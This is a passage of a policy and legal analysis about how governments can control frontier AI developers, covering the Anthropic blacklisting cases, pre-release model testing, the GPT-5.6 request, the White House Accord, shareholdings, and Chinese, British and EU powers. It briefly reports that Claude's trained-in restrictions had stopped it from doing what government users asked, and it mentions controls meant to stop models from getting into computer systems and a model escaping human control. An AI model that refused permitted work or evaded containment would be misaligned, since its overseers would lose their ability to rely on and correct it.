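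Third, Lin held that the designation violated section 3252, which covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the undersecretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised the secondary boycott, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

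Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to stop using its products. Lin noted that the company had cited a few procurement statutes only in passing, and that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution. Her ruling therefore leaves open how far a president may direct what agencies buy. A president who ordered the same ban for neutral reasons, after letting the company respond, would have a much better chance in court.

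### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately in the D.C. Circuit. In April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

The same judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537 (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether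 Claude would work when needed.

The refusals look less serious in Lin's account. Government lawyers repeatedly cited in her court an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Anthropic argued that section 4713 applies only to hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's answer, in which Katsas read "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On these readings, neither word requires a bad motive, so the Pentagon could look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it gives page references for its quotations.

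Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy did not cause the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei refused the contract term. Katsas wrote that, despite Hegseth's insults, his post was about access to the models.

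On due process, Katsas held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic its reasons promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Section 4713 allows the exclusion to come before the chance to contest it when the need is urgent. The urgency is hard to see here, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the risk, although replacing software in working military systems takes time.

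Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her dissent, she argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected to the majority's "sterilized definition", under which any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim.

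Henderson's reading fits the text better. Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions before adding "or otherwise manipulate", and such a phrase normally covers more conduct of the same kind. On the majority's reading, a software company that enforces an ordinary licence is controlling its product to deny a use. Katsas can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the older law, but that wording widens only the range of people covered and leaves the required conduct the same.

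The retaliation question is harder to decide. The timeline shows that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's opinions as long as it expected to get the contract term it wanted. It explains less well why Michael counted press statements as a security risk, or why a failed negotiation led to a public blacklisting instead of just the end of a contract.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different statutes, and Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review exclusions under section 4713. That section covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, while the statute Lin applied covers the risk that "an adversary" may "subvert" a system. A supplier can therefore meet the first definition without meeting the second. Lin's court is also in a different federal circuit, so D.C. Circuit decisions do not bind it.

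The courts disagree, though, about much of the same evidence on the constitutional questions, partly because they were judging different measures. Lin considered the president's ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation together, and the broadest measures were the hardest to explain as security precautions. Katsas had to explain only why the Pentagon had excluded Claude from its own supply chain.

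| Measure | Whom it restricts | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban | Federal agencies | Lin granted an injunction against it |
| Hegseth's boycott | Every company that does business with the military | Lin held it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin held it unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

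Anthropic gained little at the Pentagon from defeating the section 3252 designation, because section 4713 keeps Claude out of much the same work. The main gains are that civilian agencies can buy Claude again and defence contractors can use it in the rest of their business. Lin's ruling doesn't require any agency to buy it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the record of congressional debates supported the opposite conclusion.

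The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Unless it also reverses this ruling, the Pentagon can use section 4713 against other suppliers that insist on terms it considers a security risk, without showing that they intend harm.

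### What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, according to evidence in the Northern District of California case. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

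These forecasts come from a litigant, and they were never tested because Lin issued her first injunction only 27 days after the posts. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the label had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked most of the measures. The growth does suggest that Anthropic can withstand the narrower exclusion, since the section 4713 designation remained formally in force throughout the company's $16.8 billion third quarter. The main financial threat was the boycott, the measure that the government could not defend in court.

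A smaller developer might not have survived the first month. Trade associations told Lin that their members were losing contracts, reworking products that contained Claude, and worrying that they would be treated similarly. A company with that fear has good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms before anyone threatens it.

### The Pentagon and Claude after March

At first the government changed less than the posts had suggested. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports in April that officials were following Lin's injunction and letting government staff and contractors keep using Claude. But by June the Pentagon had moved most of its AI work to other suppliers.

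Other officials wanted more from Anthropic. On 17 April, ten days after the company announced Mythos, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Around the same time, according to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy the model. Lin saw this as further evidence that nobody in government really regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. The Pentagon could answer that using a model to find software flaws is less risky than building it into weapons systems, but Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the contrast.

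Much of the military still went without advanced AI tools for cyber defence. Two members of Congress, George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan, wrote to Hegseth that the designation was keeping Pentagon offices and contractors from these tools. "We're blocking our own military from using them," Whitesides said in his office's *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*.

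## Requests, contracts and shareholdings

By the end of June 2026, every frontier developer knew that saying no had led to Anthropic's blacklisting in March and an export order three months later. The government has also obtained a lot from developers through requests and contracts, and officials have discussed taking shares in the companies. A developer that agrees to such an arrangement consents to giving up some control, but how freely it consents depends largely on what officials could do to it if it refused.

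### Voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order told a group of agencies led by the NSA to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together.

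BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft, rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the NSA's director consults. The Commerce Department can stop a release with an export letter, so the voluntary process now includes an official who can compel developers.

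The order does not bind developers. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But that sentence only limits how officials may read the order, and does not change the Commerce Department's powers under the 2018 export act.

On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a detailed framework for the testing. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. It apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their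 own staff would have limited access to those models during the review.

The limit on staff access could hurt a developer more than the delay in sales, because developers use each new model to help build the next one. If a developer lost 30 days of this work on every major model, its lead over Chinese competitors would shrink noticeably.

A developer that skips the testing breaks no law, but Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, warned in July that he could restrict its models. The law firm Ropes & Gray says voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the accepted standard of care, so a company that stayed out might later look careless to a judge or an insurer.

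Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. As long as it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two similar models alike.

### The request about GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would at first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. He said the government had asked for this, The Information reported. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

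Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on the same day. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. He had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. These accounts leave unclear whether officials could reject companies, and so choose OpenAI's customers, or merely received the list.

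OpenAI was not obliged to agree, and neither White House office has the power to license a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export order against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to everyone else. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that order, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Both accounts are plausible. Officials may have been sincerely concerned about security, and OpenAI may have cooperated more readily because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

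The restriction the developer agreed to lasted only 12 days, because the administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July. An export letter could have cut off every customer's access to the model indefinitely. A developer comparing the two would probably agree to the request even if it was sure that the letter would be unlawful.

A request is also harder to challenge in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies with official action to make them suppress someone's speech. To use that ruling, OpenAI would have had to argue that releasing a model is speech and that officials had threatened the company. But OpenAI had said publicly that it was cooperating because it believed this was the fastest way to a wide release, though it added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

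### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", set no dates.

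The companies agreed to some measures on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report reprinted by the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" to monitor model safety by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

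These promises are still voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

The accord has no penalty for a company that drops out. However, Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's blacklisting, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. Public promises can also be enforced indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety controls. A company would be liable for falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but not for honestly announcing that it had changed its mind.

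So far the accord has taken little control from managers, since they appear to write their own standards. The NSA's request for a pause in code-breaking research was much more intrusive, because it affected what the companies could study.

### Rights of use in federal contracts

A contract gives the government rights that a court will enforce, but only against a company that chose to sell. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the seller's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) links this wording to one of the Pentagon's conditions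 that Anthropic had refused.

Although described as "irrevocable", the licence would have ended with the contract. The developer would have kept ownership of its base model, and the government would have used the system only "through agreed-upon methods", so it would have had no right to a copy of the weights. While the contract lasted, the developer could not have withdrawn the model from a lawful use it objected to. The clause would have overridden the developer's ordinary terms, even if an agency bought the model through another company.

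The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's "discretionary policies", but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A developer would therefore have had to turn off separate filters that enforced its own rules, but could have kept the refusals that the model had learned in training. The developer might still have lost the government's business, because the government could suspend use of a system until satisfied with its performance.

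The government would have owned any version of the model customised for it, and the developer could not have used that version for other customers without permission. An agency and a seller could agree to change these terms for a particular order.

Industry objected, and in June the GSA proposed a much narrower clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that it would limit the government to the work described in the contract and to features the developer already sells. Developers would not have to disclose model weights or trade secrets. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the new clause also drops the ban on refusals.

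Sellers could resist the GSA because they would have lost only civilian federal sales by refusing. The Pentagon had shown that it might also try to cut a company off from its other customers. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). OpenAI had signed a classified contract in February, one day after the government acted against Anthropic.

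### What a shareholding gives the government

A shareholding can last much longer than a contract, but its size is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In 2025, the US government acquired stakes in two large manufacturers on very different terms.

| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 10% of the ordinary shares | One golden share |
| How the government got it | It converted about $8.9 billion of federal funding into shares | It made the share a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company |
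| Seats on the board | None | The right to appoint one independent director |
| Power over decisions | Votes with Intel's board on most matters | A veto over moving the head office or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing some plants |

The terms of the government's Intel stake give officials almost no say in what the company makes. But Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had good reason to listen to the president even without a government shareholding. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Tan resign. Tan agreed to the stake and kept his job.

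The US Steel share cost the government nothing and gives it far more power. The administration has already used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. R Street counts a dozen companies in which the administration acquired a stake or a golden share within about a year.

It also describes reports that senior officials have held preliminary talks with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the public should own 50% of large AI companies. Owning half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not bring control unless Congress also overrode the co-founders' special share.

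A stake as large as the one in Intel would also be expensive. Ten per cent of Anthropic would cost between $67 billion and $170 billion if the company were valued at 10 to 25 times its current annual revenue. The government might think that worth paying for a share of the profits, but a better way to get control would be a golden share with a veto over releases, exports of model weights or changes to the usage restrictions. China already holds small special stakes in some of its internet companies.

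A healthy developer would be unlikely to accept such a veto voluntarily. Nippon Steel accepted one because it needed approval for a purchase. An AI developer might accept one in return for an export licence, a federal loan or the end of a supply-chain-risk designation.

### Many levers or one project

In 2024, before any of these disputes, two forecasts described how the US government would take control of frontier AI. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the government would be running a single national project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would determine which country was militarily dominant and that private labs could not protect it from Chinese spies. Officials would therefore bring the leading researchers together in a secure location. He suggested that companies might join through something like a defence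 contract, and did not think a formal seizure was necessary.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, thought a single project unlikely. They called their alternative soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control through many partial measures, without full ownership. Their argument has four steps:

1. Private American labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI that transforms the economy and warfare.
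2. Such AI will strongly affect national security and the balance of power.
3. The US government puts a very high priority on staying ahead of other countries in military power and technology.
4. It will therefore take more control over the labs wherever national security is at stake, adding measures as its concern grows.

A separate argument is that the government would stop short of ownership because buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would cause enormous legal and political resistance, and because officials mostly believe that private competition produces better technology. The government also needs to control only a few uses of AI, which it can do without owning the company. Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of possible measures, including limits on customers, rules for staff and government shareholdings, and treated full nationalisation as a last resort.

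Events since then fit the paper's conclusion well. In 2026 the government restricted who could use models, delayed a launch, arranged early testing and negotiated military contracts, all without buying a frontier developer. The first premise still holds, though by a smaller margin, since the paper cited an estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind and the figure in the recent reporting on cryptography is 90 days. Mythos's hacking abilities and the labs' discoveries in cryptography support the second premise.

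Events have supported the third premise less well. Cheng and Katzke inferred from it that Washington would avoid slowing American research unless China agreed to similar limits. But the NSA reportedly got three American companies to pause code-breaking research without such an agreement. Officials may care as much about keeping dangerous discoveries from China as about making them first, and those aims can conflict.

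Control also did not increase steadily. The GSA dropped its broad licence, Commerce lifted the export order, and Judge Lin struck down most of the measures against Anthropic. Cheng and Katzke describe a government that chooses measures to solve security problems. Their account leaves out officials who use those measures in a political quarrel, as Lin found officials had done.

The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not arrived, so it has not failed, but the government has shown little sign so far of bringing the companies into a single project. The Pentagon signed with eight companies, and the White House negotiated its accord with six that still compete with each other. His forecast would look more likely if the government moved researchers from several labs to one site or told the companies to combine their computing power.

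Cheng and Katzke's case against full nationalisation is weakest in an emergency. Officials who see AI as an important industry care a great deal about cost and legal obstacles, but those who believe a model might decide a war or escape human control care much less. A frightened Congress could also find the money quickly, as it did for the banks in 2008. If officials become that afraid, partial measures may be a stage towards a single project.

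### Ordinary regulation, or something worse?

A sceptic could say that little of this should be called nationalisation. Every large customer negotiates terms. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, which is a stricter requirement than a voluntary 30-day test, and supervisors routinely inspect banks, yet few people would call either industry nationalised.

This is a fair description of the GSA clause, which the agency published and then changed after objections. It describes the model testing less well. Drug companies work under a statute, can read the approval criteria and can challenge a refusal in court. An AI developer faces a classified threshold and an unpublished framework, and if it does what officials ask, there may be no decision for a court to review.

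The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could use such a system to give one political party early access to a powerful model, or to hold back a competitor of a company it favoured. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

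R Street objects to state ownership in every form, from nationalisation to small stakes and profit-sharing. It argues that officials would decide which companies and technical methods deserved support, so developers would spend their effort on pleasing politicians instead of competing. Its main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran it in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. R Street also fears that a government with shares in AI companies would influence their models' output.

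The argument about speech is more convincing than the one about innovation, because chatbots, unlike steel mills, answer political questions. The argument about innovation does not distinguish between very different arrangements. A golden share that keeps an unprofitable plant open clearly interferes with business decisions, but a government that holds a 10% stake and votes with management may change very little. R Street would accept generally applicable regulation instead, which could address some of the security concerns. People who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe would not object to slower innovation, but they would need to know whether officials would use a veto to slow dangerous work or to speed up military work.

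### When influence becomes capture

A developer that always agrees with the government may be captured or may share the government's views, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the two wanted different things. Government influence over a kind of decision has become capture if managers can't refuse without ruining the company and can't regain control of that decision without official permission.

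| Decision | What happened when a developer disagreed | Captured? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Anthropic kept its two restrictions, lost most of its Pentagon business and kept growing | No |
| Release of the strongest models | OpenAI accepted a 12-day delay, and Anthropic had to withdraw its models for 18 | Close to it |
| Choice of research | Three companies reportedly paused code-breaking work | Possibly, in this one field |
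| Choice of managers | The government has no known stake in a frontier developer | No |

The same contract terms might capture one company but only influence another. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but a small developer that got half its income from defence contracts probably could not.

Release decisions are the most important ones to watch. Both restrictions in June ended within three weeks, but each ended when officials agreed to it. A clearer test would come if a developer let the government's 30 days run out and then launched a model over officials' objections. If the launch went ahead and officials only complained, the nominally voluntary testing would be voluntary in practice. If Commerce responded with another export letter, the state would control releases, even though the June order disclaims any licensing power.

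## What China, Britain and smaller states can order

A developer that moved abroad to escape American orders would be subject to its new host state's orders. States differ in who can issue an order, what has to happen first, whether the company may talk about it, whether a judge can stop it in time, and how much the government pays the company.

### China's intelligence and data laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets civilian and military intelligence agencies demand this help without a judge's approval. Only the Central Military Commission directs the military agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

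Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the duty broadly. The law never defines "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which covers the economy and technology as well as defence. Officials can question people, examine their files, and commandeer communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks detention, and the law does not explain how obstruction differs from declining to help. A company can complain, perhaps only to the agency itself, that the agency has exceeded its authority, but the law has no procedure for suspending the demand while the complaint is considered.

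Other scholars, of whom Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School is the best known, think this reading ignores the law's limits. On a narrow reading, "according to law" means that an agency needs a further legal basis for its demands. Article 8 also tells the agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations. Carlsson (2025) explains in *Kinas underrättelselag* that the agencies' task under Article 11 is to gather intelligence on foreigners, and on Chinese people working with foreigners, whose activities could harm China's security and interests. Lawyers for the equipment maker Huawei made a similar argument to American regulators in 2018.

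Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that legal limits mean little if nobody can enforce them against the state. Carlsson largely agrees, finding that Chinese companies struggle to refuse because of basic power relations and custom, which existed before the law and do not depend on it. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* (2024) argues more strongly that TikTok's parent, ByteDance, has "no practical means, legal or otherwise" to resist the Communist Party.

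The narrow reading fits the text reasonably well, but it should not reassure foreign customers of a Chinese AI developer, because the law covers intelligence about foreigners even on that reading. It would help the developer more. If the army wanted a free copy of a model to plan its logistics, the company could argue that this was not intelligence work, though it would still need someone in authority who was willing to consider the argument.

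Scholars also disagree about why the law's wording changed. The May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those that had to help, but the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law. Carlsson infers that they wanted a word broad enough to cover every kind of organisation. She reads the law as covering the Chinese branch of an American developer but not its American parent. A Chinese developer could pass the state's instructions on to its subsidiaries abroad. Chinese citizens must help wherever they live, and officials can put pressure on a researcher in London through family or property in China.

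The Data Security Law of 2021 is a better fit for model weights. It defines data as "any record of information in electronic or other forms", according to a translation by SESEC (2021), a European standards project in China. That definition covers model weights as well as customers' messages, whereas most American surveillance law covers only users' data. Under Article 35, police and state-security officials may obtain data needed to protect national security or investigate crimes, and companies must cooperate. The officials need strict internal approval but not a court warrant. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. As under the DPA, the company has more reason to fear what else officials could do to it than the fine.

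Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's approval (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021). A Chinese developer with enough business in the United States could therefore receive an American warrant that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law.

### China's mobilisation law

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the Chinese state its broadest written power to requisition property. The standing committee of the national legislature can order a full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Local governments may then requisition civilian facilities, equipment, sites and other materials for the armed forces. They must return what they can afterwards and compensate owners for direct economic loss.

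A data centre clearly falls within those terms, but a copy of a model's weights may not, since the definition mainly covers physical things. Under the law, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 can also be liable for support duties during a mobilisation, with some exemptions. A Chinese engineer might therefore be unable to resign in wartime, whereas an American engineer can resign rather than fill a rated order.

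China has not ordered a national mobilisation under this law, and it can control a developer in peacetime without one.

### Golden shares and travel approvals

In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of those bodies was a fund controlled by China's internet regulator. That fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. China calls these "special management shares", and foreigners usually call them golden shares.

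Such a stake gives officials early knowledge of a company's plans and a formal say in them at almost no cost, but it does not let them outvote the other directors. The known stakes are in subsidiaries that run news, video and social media services, and Beijing seems to have acquired them mainly to supervise content. ByteDance and Alibaba now also train large AI models, but a seat on a video subsidiary's board doesn't necessarily give the state influence over that work.

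Travel limits affect AI research more directly. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China has long held the passports of some academics and state executives. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) says that the focus on AI and private companies is new, and that nobody outside government seems to know whether officials choose people by seniority or by role. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). The report adds that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family.

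The legal basis for these approvals is unclear. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export*, 2026). A citizen who harms national security while abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after returning. Either a central government department or the person's home province can impose that ban, and no judge takes part in the decision (Mok, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, 2026).

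Both provisions require some wrongdoing. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026) finds that the rules add no general requirement to get approval before leaving, so a researcher who has done nothing wrong but must still ask permission is being restricted under some other power. An older law lets central government departments stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving, which could cover a researcher with valuable knowledge. A Taiwanese official told Reuters (*China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*, 2026) that the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis. Taiwan's government is not neutral, but the reported curbs on AI staff began months before the rules, which supports the official's view.

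An essay in the Cairo Review calls Beijing's general approach "state steering". Officials decide which models companies may register for public use, influence who gets computing power, and bring private developers into projects with state-owned firms. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin, without taking any shares themselves. According to the essay, even a serious crisis would probably bring tighter licensing and direct instructions before any formal seizure. It also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American labs openly sell to the Pentagon. Despite its strong powers over developers, Beijing has so far asked them for less military help than Washington has, at least in public.

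### Britain

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block, unwind or set conditions on deals. Buyers must get approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company in sensitive sectors, including parts of AI. Ministers can also review smaller deals and purchases of assets if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

The act's definition of an asset includes information with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. A licence to use model weights would almost certainly qualify. In July 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although the company was not buying any part of the university.

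Ministers can use the act only when there is a deal, so they could not rely on it to make a British lab with stable ownership supply a model or remove its safeguards. A funding round, a merger or a transfer of weights to a foreign partner could allow them to impose lasting conditions on where the weights stay and who may see them. Anyone who breaks an order can face up to five years in prison. The government publishes a notice of each final order but can leave out sensitive details.

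A company normally has 28 days to ask for judicial review, and judges are reluctant to second-guess ministers on national security. In 2022 ministers ordered the investment group LetterOne, whose founders included Russians under sanctions, to sell a small broadband company. The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge in November 2024.

Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would go much further. They have almost the force of an act of Parliament and can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". The government can make them if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. It must consider the regulations urgent and existing law inadequate, and they must be proportionate. Both houses must approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they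 expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones.

Ministers could probably use these powers to seize a model that was attacking British networks, because damage to communications systems counts as a threat to human welfare. But they could not use the powers just to get the armed forces a better model. Courts can quash regulations made under the powers, as they can other ministerial rules. No government had used the powers by the end of the coronavirus pandemic, during which ministers chose to use other laws.

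Britain's Patents Act 1977 allows Crown use, which means a government department, or a company it authorises in writing, may use a patented invention for public services without the owner's consent. The department must agree terms with the owner or let a court set them, and it may also have to compensate the owner for a lost contract. Neither this power nor its American equivalent covers a developer's secrets.

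These limits matter less if the government has a majority in Parliament. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. In 1964 Britain's highest court held that the Burmah Oil Company was entitled to compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The next year Parliament cancelled the right to such compensation, for past as well as future destruction.

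Parliament can also write the rules for valuing a company. In February 2008 it passed a law in three days that let ministers nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank would get no more state support, and the shareholders received nothing. British judges upheld this, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. A profitable AI developer would be in a much stronger position than a failed bank, but if it depended on government computing or contracts, Parliament could tell the valuer to ignore them. Parliament can also act quickly outside a banking crisis, as it did when it passed the British Steel act of 2025 in a day.

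### The European Union and France

The European Union has much weaker powers over companies than its member states do. Its closest equivalent to the DPA is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which was adopted in 2024 and has applied since May 2026. The Council, made up of member states' ministers, must first declare an emergency. The European Commission can then send companies "priority-rated requests" to make or supply scarce goods. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts or risk a fine from the Commission. The requests cover goods, so they probably can't be used to get access to a hosted AI model.

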